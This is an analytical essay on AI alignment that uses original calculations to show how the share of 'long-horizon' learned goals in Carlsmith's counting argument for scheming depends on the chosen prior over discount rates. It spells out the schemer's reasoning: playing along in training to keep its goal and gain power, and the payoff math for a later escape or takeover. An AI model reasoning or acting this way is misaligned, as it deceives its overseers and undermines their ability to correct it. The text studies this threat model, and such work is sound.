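# Choosing a prior over discount rates for learned goals

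## What is the discount rate of a learned goal, and which argument depends on it?

A discount rate measures how much less an outcome counts for an agent because it comes later. Economists use it to describe how people trade money today against money next year. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, researchers use it to weight later rewards against immediate ones. The discount rate of a learned goal is a less familiar idea. Training may leave an AI system with a goal, in the sense that the system makes and carries out plans to bring about certain outcomes, and that goal may cover the next few moments, the next year or the whole future. The system acquires this time preference through training, without anyone specifying it.

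The discount rate of a learned goal matters to the debate about whether AI systems will scheme, meaning that they perform well in training as a way to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer if they were used to train a goal-directed system somewhat above human level on long real-world tasks. He based this partly on a counting argument that a very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme, while the goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. But a goal can lead to scheming only if it gives enough weight to the distant future, so the argument depends on how common such goals are. This is harder to define than it seems when patience varies continuously.

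### Discount factor, discount rate and effective horizon

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in ten steps. In the standard model, each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by the same number γ, the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) traces this model to a 1937 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, so the agent is indifferent when 2γ^10 = 1, which gives γ = 2^(−1/10), or about 0.933. An agent with a higher γ is more patient and waits for the 2, while one with a lower γ takes the 1. If the delayed reward is R times as large and arrives after n steps, the agent is indifferent when γ = R^(−1/n), so an experimenter can estimate an agent's γ by varying R and n and observing its choices.

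The discount rate ρ = −ln γ expresses the same preference in continuous time, so that γ^t = e^(−ρt). At the point of indifference above, ρ is about 0.069 per step. Fedus and colleagues derive this formula from risk. If an agent faces a constant hazard of ρ per unit of time, its chance of surviving to time t is e^(−ρt), and γ is its chance of surviving one more step. So an agent may discount later outcomes because it cares less about them or because it doubts it will survive to see them. Only the first reason is part of its goal, since the second depends on its beliefs and changes when they do.

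A third way to express patience is the effective horizon, H = 1/(1−γ). This is the sum of the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so it equals the value the agent would place on a reward of 1 at every step forever.

| γ | ρ (per step) | H (steps) | Value now of 2 in ten steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 0 | takes 1 now |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.002 | takes 1 now |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 10 | 0.70 | takes 1 now |
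| 0.99 | 0.01005 | 100 | 1.81 | waits |
| 0.999 | 0.0010005 | 1,000 | 1.98 | waits |

An agent with γ = 0 is exactly myopic, giving no weight to anything after the present step. If γ = 1, there is no discounting, so ρ = 0 and H is infinite. When γ is close to 1, H is nearly 1/ρ. The effective horizon is only a rough guide, since for γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps hold about 63% of the weight of an endless, even stream of rewards, and later steps hold the rest. All three quantities also depend on how long a step is. For example, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of under two minutes if each step lasts a second, and more than three months if each step lasts a day.

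From γ = 0.9 onwards, each row of the table multiplies H by ten, while the gap in γ between rows shrinks from 0.09 to 0.009. What it means to spread probability evenly over the goals therefore depends heavily on the parameterization (the variable used to label them), although that choice doesn't change the goals themselves.

Here "discount rate" always means ρ, as in economics, so a discount rate of zero means perfect patience. Teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an engineering college in Indiana, instead use the term for γ and describe an agent with γ = 0 as "myopic". Some forum posts do the same, so in them "a discount rate of zero" means total impatience.

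### The engineer's discount factor, the goal's patience and the length of a task

Engineers who train a system by reinforcement learning usually choose a discount factor γ for the training algorithm, and this number need not describe anything in the world. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) note that discounting is the more popular way to define optimal behaviour even though many environments have no inherent notion of it, and they call the factor engineers supply in those cases "artificial". According to Fedus and colleagues, the size of γ helps keep learning stable, and some researchers tune it like any other setting.

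OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019, shows how much the horizon set by the discount factor γ can differ from other measures of time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) computes the horizon as T/(1−γ), where T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds of game time. The developers took a skilled agent trained with γ = 0.9993, a horizon of about 180 seconds, and resumed its training with longer horizons. Its win rate kept rising up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though with diminishing returns. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the system's γ as 1 − 1/6300, or 0.999841, which is a horizon of 14 minutes at the same step length.

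The average game lasts 40 minutes, or about 18,000 steps. With γ = 0.9993, a victory 40 minutes away counts for about three millionths as much as an immediate one; with γ = 0.999841, it counts for about 6% as much. Both values give a training horizon of minutes, shorter than the average game. The system could still learn to play whole games because the reward also covered events along the way, such as kills and destroyed towers. The learning algorithm traced errors back through only 16 steps at a time, a little over two seconds. We can't tell from any of these figures what weight, if any, the network's learned goal gave to events after the end of the game.

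The length of task a system can complete is a capability, which is distinct from its preference for sooner or later outcomes. A bricklayer who spends each day's wages by nightfall can work for years on a cathedral, and a system might want something a century from now but lack the skill to plan an afternoon. The two may well go together in practice. Carlsmith thinks that goals about outcomes beyond the period training optimizes over are more likely in models that developers deliberately train to pursue long-term aims, such as earning a company money over the next year. But that is a claim about what training tends to produce, and we can't infer a goal's discount rate from either the training settings or a record of completed tasks.

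### What counts as an episode

Carlsmith sets the boundary for a goal that reaches "past training" at the end of the incentivized episode, which is the period after an action over which training directly pushes the model to optimise. In a training run from 1 January to 1 July, an incentivized episode can last at most six months, because no update to the model could have depended on anything that happened after the run ended. It can also be much shorter. A beyond-episode goal gives weight to consequences after the incentivized episode ends.

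People more often use "episode" for any natural unit with a reward at its end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode and warns against assuming that the two coincide. In his example, an agent chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and passing a reward of 10 to the agent that acts the next day. If a day is an episode, training should teach the agent to take the 1. Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which simple agents trained by policy gradients, a common method that adjusts behaviour directly towards higher reward, learned to do this. Some agents trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, instead learned to pass on the 10 almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm was supposed to ignore reward from later days. A more ordinary example is a language model, which is trained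 to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The usual architecture gives the model an incentive to prepare for later tokens as well, so someone who treats each prediction as an episode might wrongly conclude that training never pushes the model to look further ahead.

L is the length of the incentivized episode in steps. The model may learn a goal that extends beyond L steps. Carlsmith imagines a model that is trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes and learns the goal of maximising gold coins over all time. He also notes that some people plan on a scale of trillions of years, though evolution has run for only a few billion.

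Discounting blurs the line between within-episode and beyond-episode goals. Any γ above zero gives some weight to every later moment, so strictly speaking almost every discounted goal is a beyond-episode goal. A workable rule is to call a goal long-horizon when its effective horizon, H, exceeds the episode length, L. For an episode of 1,000 steps and an endless, even stream of rewards, a goal with H = 1,000 places 37% of its total weight after the episode. At H = 10,000 the figure is 90%, and at H = 100 it is about 0.004%. The threshold is a convention, but the weight beyond the episode shrinks so quickly below it that moderate changes to the threshold seldom turn a negligible concern for the future into a serious one.

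### Why "most goals" needs a prior

"Most possible goals" has no meaning as plain as "most of the balls in this bag", because goals can't be counted the way balls can. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems infinite, so it needs a measure (a rule that assigns a size to each region of the space) rather than a literal count. He adds that a real computer allows only finitely many settings of a network's parameters, which one could in principle count. But that would be a count of networks, and it would weight each goal by the number of networks that realise it, which nobody knows.

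Counting cannot show that most discount factors are high or that most are low, because there are exactly as many numbers between 0 and 0.5 as there are between 0.5 and 1, or between 0.999 and 1. Settling the question requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over goals before the evidence from training comes in. Given a prior, "most goals are long-horizon" means that the goals with H > L together receive more than half of the probability. The claim is neither true nor false without a prior, and whether it is true may depend on which prior is used.

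A prior can describe an observer's uncertainty about a training process she does not understand, or it can describe the process itself, as the frequency with which repeated training runs would arrive at each goal if the data did not distinguish between them. An observer can reasonably spread her probability evenly over a range of goals even if the process strongly favours a small part of that range.

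### The counting argument, step by step

A schemer in Carlsmith's sense must meet three conditions. It understands that it is a model in training and what training rewards, which he calls situational awareness. It has a beyond-episode goal. And it seeks reward on the episode because it believes this will bring power to itself or to other AIs, and that this power will help achieve its goal. The usual argument for this last belief is goal-guarding, the idea that training is less likely to change a model's goal if the model scores well, so the goal survives until the model can act on it freely.

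The counting argument compares schemers with other models that would also earn high reward. In outline it runs:

1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards gold coins collected on the episode, the model must want exactly those coins, or something that goes very closely with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any beyond-episode goal. It might want paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness, and each of these would give it the same reason to collect the coins for now.
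3. In this sense there are more schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps during training, to select a schemer.

A model whose goal is only to make paperclips during this episode gains nothing by collecting the coins that training rewards. It makes paperclips instead, scores badly, and training changes it. If its goal is to make paperclips over all time, it can collect coins now and make paperclips later. Schemers' goals can therefore concern an enormous variety of things, but they must extend past the episode.

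A goal that extends past the episode isn't quite enough to motivate scheming because, as Carlsmith observes, escape or takeover has to come while the model still cares. Suppose a system gives up 1 unit now by playing along and, after 1,000 steps, has a 10% chance of getting something worth 1,000 units. The expected gain is 100 units before discounting, so it outweighs the loss only if 100γ^1000 is above 1. This requires γ to exceed 0.9954, an effective horizon of about 218 steps. If the prize were ten thousand times larger, a horizon of 73 steps would be enough. High stakes can therefore make up for a good deal of impatience, which fits Carlsmith's remark that very ambitious models might scheme even at long odds. But with a horizon of 10 steps, an outcome 1,000 steps away keeps only about 10^(−46) of its value, which is too little for any plausible prize to make up for.

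Carlsmith calls the argument above the strict counting argument and does not endorse it. It would work if gradient descent picked at random among individual high-reward models, but he sees no good reason to think it does. The same reasoning would show that nobody will ever build a working car, because almost no arrangement of car parts is one. He also gives a toy calculation in which there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can halve the space of candidates, 100 steps of selection against schemers cancel that advantage, and a very large training run may take more than a million steps.

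Carlsmith is moved by a looser version, the hazy counting argument. According to this argument, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer with high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training avoids them all. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal.

The toy ratio also gives a sense of how much patience could matter. Suppose each goal pairs a subject matter with a degree of patience, and the schemers' advantage of 2^100 comes from subject matter alone. If only one goal in a hundred were long-horizon, that advantage would shrink by a factor of 100, which is fewer than seven of its hundred doublings, and the strict argument would barely be affected. But Carlsmith says he made the ratio up, and nobody has a real one. The smaller the advantage from subject matter, the more the argument depends on the share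 of goals that are patient. For the hazy version, where no ratio converts directly into a probability, it matters a good deal whether learned goals are patient by default or training would have to add patience as a special feature.

### Do goals come without a time limit?

Carlsmith's basic reason for expecting beyond-episode goals is his suspicion that goals "don't come with temporal limitations by default" and that it takes extra work to make a model indifferent to what happens after some point. For example, a model that gets five minutes for each maths problem could naturally learn the goal "Solve the problem I've been given", which doesn't imply that the solution stops mattering after five minutes. He compares this to people who discount the future only where it is uncertain or outside their control. It is a separate question whether a goal without a time limit is also simpler in a sense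 that training favours.

He weighs this against the fact that training does not directly push towards such goals and penalises them whenever they reduce reward. Suppose the maths model calculates that spending its five minutes on an impassioned letter to the world would make the problem more likely to be solved eventually. If it writes the letter, it will get no reward, and training will move it away from whatever led it to do so.

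Carlsmith's discussion of how a model might represent time is less conclusive than either consideration. He defines an episode as a stretch of calendar time, but a model may instead track steps in a simulation, tokens in a conversation, or the hundred clicks and keystrokes it has for an assistant's task. These units don't convert to hours and days at a fixed rate, since training may pause for a week between two steps, or a user may take a month to reply. Carlsmith suspects this makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a limit in the model's own units need not coincide with the end of the episode. But a goal limited to a hundred keystrokes differs from a goal with no limit, because it still has a finite reach, which may be longer or shorter than the episode.

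Some goals are confined to the episode even though they include no time limit. A model might want its answer to be honest and not care what the answer leads to. It would be indifferent to next year because it values a property of the answer itself. So although the maths example shows that a goal can easily lack a time limit, such a goal need not give the model a stake in the future. The two examples leave open which kind of goal training would produce more often.

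This discussion also doesn't map neatly onto the continuous scale of γ. A goal with no time limit has γ = 1 exactly, so every later moment counts as much as the present one. Carlsmith's episode-confined goal has full weight up to L and none after that. His "default" is therefore a claim about the single value γ = 1. If he is right, a prior over discount factors should put a lump of probability on that value, and how the rest is spread matters little. Otherwise, learned goals may fall anywhere on the scale, and most of the question is how to spread the probability across it.

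### The objection from indifference

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, reject counting arguments for scheming altogether. They object to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour some. They argue that the principle works for fair coins and dice because people make them to behave that way, but that in other cases the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", for example, every event has a probability of one half.

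The standard illustration is Bertrand's paradox, which a later forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, applies to AI goals. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints uniformly around the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a point uniformly along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint uniformly over the disc. Each method samples a different quantity uniformly, and the post concludes that "random" has no meaning until one knows how the sampling works.

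Belrose and Pope also parody the counting argument. A network that generalises from its training data has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorises the data can do anything on other inputs. There are therefore vastly more memorisers, and by parallel reasoning training should produce one. For a network trained on 992 problems in four-digit addition, there are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and practically every function that fits the 992 problems fails on the rest. Networks trained on such a task still learn to add, so gradient descent clearly does not choose evenly among the functions that fit. Belrose and Pope reject the counting argument and consider other arguments for scheming no better, so they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

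Carlsmith grants that his hazy reasoning, applied in advance to memorisation, would have given it substantial weight, but he denies that this would have been a mistake for someone who knew nothing about how networks behave. He gives the analogy of Bob, who eats out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If nobody knows which cuisine Bob likes, Carlsmith finds it strange to be confident that he did not eat Chinese. If we then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we learn something about his taste in leisure, but this hardly shows that the number of restaurants of each kind is irrelevant to where he ate. Carlsmith adds that people who reject indifference outright should explain the cases where everybody relies on something like it, such as a murder in a town of a thousand people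 with no clues as to the killer.

The reply defends a modest claim, that a count can be a reason to take a possibility seriously when little else is known. It does not restore the inference from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer", which Carlsmith had never accepted. He also agrees that direct evidence of what gradient descent favours would quickly outweigh any count. The remaining disagreement is over how much weight a count deserves before such evidence is available. *counting arguments in ai safety* takes a middle position, that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works.

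Belrose and Pope also deny that a network contains a separate goal that explains its behaviour, which directly calls into question the idea of a learned discount rate. They regard talk of an AI's goals as a way of summarising what it does, whereas Carlsmith's argument assumes that the system is goal-directed. This dispute affects patience less than most properties of goals, because patience can be defined by choices alone. A system that consistently turns down 1 now for 2 in ten steps behaves as if its γ were above 0.933, whatever is inside it. An experimenter can also test whether a single γ fits all its choices.

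A commenter under the same forum post made perhaps the best case for counting despite Bertrand's paradox. He argued that having many ways to lay out the space of goals may not matter if nearly all of them agree that friendly goals fill only a tiny part of it. No one can check this for goals in general, because no one can list the layouts, but we can check it for patience, where the variables in ordinary use are γ, ρ, H and their logarithms. Once we fix a variable's range, a uniform distribution over it gives a definite share of goals with H > L. If the shares roughly agree across variables, Belrose and Pope's objection would lose its force for this one ingredient of the counting argument. Otherwise, "most goals are long-horizon" will mean nothing until somebody defends a choice of variable.

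## What share of goals is long-horizon under each parameterization?

The share of goals that is long-horizon depends almost entirely on which variable we spread probability evenly over. For a training episode of 1,000 steps, the share is 0.1% if that variable is the discount factor γ, and 99.9999% if it is the effective horizon H, up to a billion steps. The share is about 67% for the logarithm of H and about 50% for the logarithm of the discount rate ρ. These ordinary parameterizations don't agree even roughly, so the defence of counting arguments that relies on such agreement fails for discount rates.

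These figures are original calculations, not published estimates. They assume that each goal has geometric discounting with a constant γ, that γ is independent of the goal's content, and that steps have a fixed length. A goal counts as long-horizon when H exceeds the episode length L. The priors do not reflect any evidence from training, and they are smooth, so they put no probability on γ = 1 exactly.

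That last assumption is wrong if goals have no time limit by default, as Carlsmith suspects. If a goal has γ = 1 with probability q, and its γ otherwise follows a smooth prior that makes a share s of goals long-horizon, the total long-horizon share is q + (1−q)s. With q at 10%, the lowest share above rises from 0.1% to 10.1%.

### Moving a prior from one variable to another

Goals with γ between 0.9 and 0.99 have H between 10 and 100. This range is 0.09 wide on the γ scale, so an even spread from 0 to 1 gives it a probability of 9%. It is 90 steps wide on the H scale, so an even spread from 1 to 10^9 gives it a probability of 90 in a billion. On the logarithmic scale, it covers one of the nine factors of ten between 1 and 10^9, so an even spread gives it a probability of 11.1%.

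The next range, with H between 100 and 1,000, gets 0.9% of goals under the first parameterization, 900 parts in a billion under the second and again 11.1% under the third. Each time the range moves up by a factor of ten, the first share falls tenfold, the second rises tenfold and the third stays the same.

The general rule is that a set of goals must have the same probability whichever variable we use to describe it. Let p(γ) be the density of probability over γ and q(H) the density over H. For a small interval dγ and the matching interval dH,

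q(H) dH = p(γ) dγ.

Since γ = 1 − 1/H, dγ/dH is 1/H², so a small increase dγ lengthens the horizon by H² dγ. At γ = 0.5, where H is 2, adding 0.0001 to γ lengthens the horizon by 0.0004 steps. At γ = 0.99, where H is 100, the same addition lengthens it by about one step. An equal amount of probability is spread over 2,500 times as much of the H scale in the second case, so the density over H is 2,500 times lower.

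If γ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p(γ) = 1, and the rule gives q(H) = 1/H² for H ≥ 1. Integrating this density from h to infinity gives a probability of 1/h that H exceeds a threshold h. The same result follows directly from the spread over γ, because H exceeds h exactly when γ exceeds 1 − 1/h, and the interval from 1 − 1/h to 1 has length 1/h.

A uniform prior over H needs a cutoff H_max, because a constant density over an unlimited range cannot integrate to one. The density is then q(H) = 1/(H_max − 1), and the share of goals with horizons above h is (H_max − h)/(H_max − 1). In terms of γ, the density is 1/[(H_max − 1)(1−γ)²], which rises very steeply as γ approaches 1.

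The log-uniform prior over H spreads probability evenly over u = ln H, from 0 to ln H_max. Since du = dH/H, the density over H is 1/(H ln H_max). The share above h is the fraction of the logarithmic range above ln h, which is 1 − ln h / ln H_max. On the γ scale, the density is 1/[(1−γ) ln H_max], which also rises towards γ = 1, but much less steeply than under an even spread over H.

A prior over the discount rate ρ needs its own conversion to a prior over the discount factor γ. Fedus and colleagues derive it for a rate that represents an uncertain risk of dying, and the algebra is the same when the rate represents impatience. Since γ = e^(−ρ), we have dρ = −dγ/γ, where the minus sign only reflects that ρ falls as γ rises. An exponential distribution over ρ with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−ρ/k), therefore becomes the density (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1) over γ. When k = 1, this density equals 1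 for every γ, so a uniform prior over the discount factor is the same as an exponential prior over the discount rate with a mean of 1 per step. Calling the uniform prior over γ neutral therefore means assuming that, under a typical goal, an outcome loses most of its value when it is delayed by a step or two.

A uniform prior over ρ from 0 to k gives γ a density of 1/(kγ) between e^(−k) and 1. With k = 1, the long-horizon share for L = 1,000 is again about 0.1%, and a larger k lowers it further. The log-uniform prior over ρ, by contrast, has density 1/[ρ ln(ρ_max/ρ_min)], where ρ_min and ρ_max are the lowest and highest rates allowed. H exceeds h when ρ is below −ln(1 − 1/h), which is very close to 1/h for long horizons, so the share above h is close to ln(1/(hρ_min)) / ln(ρ_max/ρ_min).

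### Four priors over the same goals

The standard case has an episode length of L = 1,000 steps and a longest horizon of H_max = 10^9 steps. If a step lasts one second, these are about 17 minutes and about 32 years. The log-uniform prior over ρ covers rates from 10^(−9) to 10^3 per step.

| Probability spread evenly over | Range | Probability that H > h | Share with H > 1,000 | Median H (steps) |
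|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 0 to 1 | 1/h | 0.1% | 2 |
| H | 1 to 10^9 | (H_max − h)/(H_max − 1) | 99.9999% | about 5×10^8 |
| ln H | H from 1 to 10^9 | 1 − ln h / ln H_max | 66.7% | about 32,000 |
| ln ρ | ρ from 10^(−9) to 10^3 | about ln(1/(hρ_min)) / ln(ρ_max/ρ_min) | about 50% | about 1,000 |

Because γ = 1 − 1/H, a uniform prior over γ is also uniform over 1/H. It therefore favours short horizons about as strongly as a uniform prior over H favours long ones. The log-uniform prior over H is halfway between the two.

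The two logarithmic priors give different shares only because they assign different probability to very impatient goals. For long horizons, H is nearly 1/ρ, so a uniform prior over log H is nearly uniform over log ρ. If the rates stopped at 1 per step, the last row would also give 66.7%. But they continue up to 1,000 per step, and the range from 1 to 1,000 holds a quarter of the probability. Goals in that range are almost completely myopic, with γ below 0.37 and horizons between 1 and 1.6 steps, which is only a small part of the H scale.

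The prior also affects how long the horizons are among goals with H above 1,000. Under the uniform prior over γ, half of these goals have a horizon under 2,000 steps, and nine in ten have one under 10,000. Their median horizon is a million steps under the log-uniform prior over H and about 500 million under the uniform prior over H.

None of these shares would make much difference to Carlsmith's invented ratio of 2^100. But suppose schemer-like goals outnumbered the others by only 100 to 1 before we excluded those that aren't long-horizon. A long-horizon share of 0.1% would leave one schemer-like goal for every ten others, while a share of 66.7% would leave about 67 for every one. The choice of variable would then determine which group is larger.

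Engineers face the same choice when they pick discount factors for training. Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2019), in *Gamma-Nets*, wanted a single network to predict a signal over any timescale, so they had to decide which timescales to train it on. They warned that drawing γ uniformly would favour very short timescales, while drawing the horizon H uniformly would put little emphasis on short ones. Their robot arm experiments used horizons between 1 and 100 steps. Over that range, a uniform prior over γ puts 9% of the probability on horizons above ten steps, a uniform prior over H puts 91%, and the log-uniform prior puts 50%.

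They also measured the effect on a simple task of predicting a square wave that repeats every 100 steps. At each step they trained the predictor on six timescales, fixing two at 1 and 100 steps and drawing the other four at random. Over 100 runs for each method, drawing all four from the γ scale gave lower errors at short timescales and higher errors at long ones than drawing them from the H scale. Drawing two from each scale tended to match whichever error was lower. The parameterization therefore affected what the network learned to predict, but the experiment did not test its effect on learned goals.

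Others have chosen something closer to the logarithmic version. *Agent57* (2020), which describes a system that plays Atari games, spaces 24 of its 32 discount factors evenly in log(1−γ), which is equivalent to even spacing in ln H. Fedus and colleagues likewise chose a set that emphasises larger values of γ rather than a uniformly spaced one. These choices were made to help learning, so they aren't evidence of how often training produces patient goals.

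### The effect of the cutoff

The uniform prior over γ needs no cutoff, and excluding horizons above 10^5 steps lowers its long-horizon share only from 0.1% to 0.099%. The uniform prior over H is almost as stable in the standard case, where the same cutoff lowers its share only to 99%. More than half of its probability lies above L when H_max exceeds about 2L, which is 2,000 steps here.

The log-uniform prior over H is much more sensitive. Its share above L is 1 − ln L / ln H_max, so most goals are long-horizon only if H_max exceeds L². For L = 1,000, that threshold is a million steps. The share is 40% with H_max = 10^5 and 75% with H_max = 10^12.

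There is no obvious value for H_max. Suppose again that a step lasts one second. If the longest horizon we allow is a year, the log-uniform prior makes 60% of goals long-horizon. If we allow a trillion years, because some people do plan on that scale, the share is 85%. Multiplying the cutoff by a trillion adds only 25 percentage points. The cutoff matters most when it is not far above the episode length. Someone might choose such a cutoff if they think training rarely produces goals with horizons much longer than the training tasks.

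If we remove the arbitrary cutoff by letting H_max grow without limit, the long-horizon share approaches 100% under both the uniform and the log-uniform prior over H. This happens for every value of L, even for an episode longer than the age of the universe. In the limit, all of the probability has moved beyond any finite horizon, and no probability distribution is left. The 100% share results from removing the cutoff, so it can't support a claim about goals.

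Under the log-uniform prior over ρ, the long-horizon share depends on both cutoffs. It is above one half when ρ_min × ρ_max is below about 1/L². In the standard case the product is 10^(−6), which equals 1/L² for L = 1,000, so the 50% in the table comes from the range chosen. Lowering the highest rate from 10^3 to 1 per step raises the share to 67%, and raising it to 10^6 lowers the share to 40%. Keeping the highest rate at 10^3 and raising the lowest from 10^(−9) to 10^(−5) lowers the share to 25%.

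The threshold given by the L² rule depends on how long a step lasts, because the rule squares the number of steps in an episode. For a one-day episode, H_max must exceed about 237 years if a step lasts a second, but only about 3.9 years if a step lasts a minute. The log-uniform prior over H starts at one step, so a longer step removes the shortest horizons from its range.

### The effect of the time unit

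The time horizon implied by a discount factor depends on the length of a step. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated engine to act at intervals ranging from 0.25 to 8 units of simulated time. A fixed γ would have given each controller a different horizon, so they fixed the horizon at 10 units and set γ to 1 minus the interval divided by the horizon. This gives γ = 0.975 for the shortest interval and γ = 0.2 for the longest. They report that training went better this way than with a fixed γ.

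The same issue undermines an even spread over γ as a prior. Suppose we instead spread probability evenly over the discount factor per 1,000 steps, γ^1000. A goal with γ = 0.999 has a factor of 0.368 per 1,000 steps, and more patient goals have higher factors, so the long-horizon share is now the probability above 0.368. With the same episode, goals and rule for calling a goal long-horizon, that share rises from 0.1% to about 63%, and the median horizon rises from 2 steps to about 1,440.

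More generally, an even spread over the discount factor per m steps gives a long-horizon share of 1 − (1 − 1/L)^m. For an episode of 1,000 seconds, the share is 0.1% with the discount factor per second, 5.8% with the factor per minute and 97% with the factor per hour. The shares differ because an even spread over the discount factor is equivalent to an exponential distribution over ρ whose average depends on the unit. The average discount rate is 1 per second if we use the factor per second but 1 per hour if we use the factor per hour, so choosing a unit amounts to guessing how patient a typical goal is.

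The other priors respond to the unit in different ways. Suppose we merge every 1,000 steps into one and keep the longest horizon at the same length of time:

- The uniform prior over H still gives a share above 99.9999%.
- The log-uniform prior over H rises from 66.7% to 96.7%, because horizons shorter than one new step drop out and three of its nine factors of ten go with them.
- The log-uniform prior over ρ doesn't change at all, provided that we convert its two cutoffs to the new unit along with everything else. Whether that stability is a reason to prefer it is a separate matter.

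Language-model agents have at least two natural units of time, the token and the turn, so engineering practice doesn't settle which to use. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on software repairs in which each training attempt can use up to 65,536 tokens and up to 60 turns, where a turn is one round of interaction with the tools. An attempt that reaches both limits averages about 1,092 tokens per turn. A uniform prior over the discount factor per token gives a long-horizon share of 0.0015%, while a uniform prior over the factor per turn gives about 1.7%. For a log-uniform prior over H with a maximum of a billion tokens, the share is about 46% if the shortest horizon is one token and about 70% if it is one turn. If a model tracks time in units of its own, as Carlsmith suggests it may, those units affect the prior as well as the boundary of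 the episode.

### The effect of the threshold

Training episodes are getting longer. Carlsmith expected that developers who want AI systems to carry out long tasks might train them on very long episodes. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), which reports on training a trillion-parameter model, a single attempt at a task can fill a context of 262,144 tokens. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes training research agents on contexts of 128,000 tokens and more than 75 rounds of tool use. It uses a technique called Progressive Horizon Expansion, which lengthens the attempts as training proceeds, because agents early in training make poor use of long, compute-intensive attempts. L can therefore change even within one training run.

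A longer episode raises the threshold L that the horizon H must exceed, so the long-horizon share falls under every prior, but by very different amounts. The table counts each token as one step and uses the same ranges as the standard case.

| Episode length L (tokens) | Even over γ | Even over H | Even over ln H | Even over ln ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9999% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
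| 65,536 | 0.0015% | 99.993% | 46.5% | 34.9% |
| 262,144 | 0.00038% | 99.97% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 33.3% | 25.0% |

Under the uniform prior over γ, the share of goals that are long-horizon is inversely proportional to the episode length L. Under the uniform prior over H, adding 1,000 tokens to the episode lowers the share by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Each tenfold increase in L lowers the share by 11 percentage points under the log-uniform prior over H and by about 8 under the log-uniform prior over ρ. Under the log-uniform prior over H, most goals are long-horizon for an episode of 1,000 tokens, but not for either of the two episode lengths taken from current training.

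A goal with a horizon of 100,000 tokens counts as long-horizon when L is 65,536 but not when L is 262,144, although the goal is the same. A lower share of long-horizon goals also doesn't necessarily mean less danger. Carlsmith observes that a model that cares only about reward within the episode has no reason to support a takeover whose benefits would come after the episode ends. If takeover is at least six months away, an episode shorter than six months gives some protection. Lengthening the episode weakens that protection, because the model then cares about reward further into the future, even without a beyond-episode goal.

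The right value of L may also be unclear. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers have 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep only the agent that does best in the final game. If an agent could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one, this selection would put some pressure on it to do so. If a game lasts 1,000 steps, we could set L at 1,000, or at 100,000 if we count that pressure. Under the log-uniform prior over H, 67% of goals are long-horizon in the first case and 44% in the second. Carlsmith thinks such outer rounds of selection may push much more weakly than gradient descent does, which is a reason to use the lower value of L, although the pressure still wouldn't be zero.

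The definition of a horizon is a convention too. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the number of steps after which only a chosen fraction ε of the total discount weight remains. For geometric discounting, this is log_γ ε, rounded up. With γ = 0.999, the horizon is 693 steps for ε = 1/2, 1,000 for ε = 1/e (about 37%) and 4,603 for ε = 1%. The formula H = 1/(1−γ) approximates the horizon for ε = 1/e.

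If we call a goal long-horizon when more than 1% of its weight falls after step 1,000, every goal with H above about 218 qualifies. The share of long-horizon goals then rises from 0.1% to 0.46% under the even spread over γ, from 67% to 74% under the log-uniform prior over H, and from 50% to 56% under the log-uniform prior over ρ. These changes are small compared with the differences between priors.

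The shares change much more if we count only goals whose horizons reach the time when scheming would produce its benefits. Suppose each step is one second and, as in Carlsmith's case, takeover is at least six months away. A goal with a horizon of 20 minutes is long-horizon for an episode of 1,000 seconds, but it gives essentially no weight to anything six months off. If we require H to exceed six months, about 16 million steps, only one goal in 16 million qualifies under the uniform prior over γ, while 98% still qualify under the uniform prior over H. The share falls from 67% in the standard case to 20% under the logarithmic prior over H, and from 50% to 15% under the logarithmic prior over ρ. This requirement is stricter than necessary, since a large enough prize can motivate scheming even when the goal's horizon is several times shorter than the wait. But requiring only a fifth of six months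 would raise the two logarithmic shares to only about 28% and 21%.

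## Is exact myopia a single point or a region?

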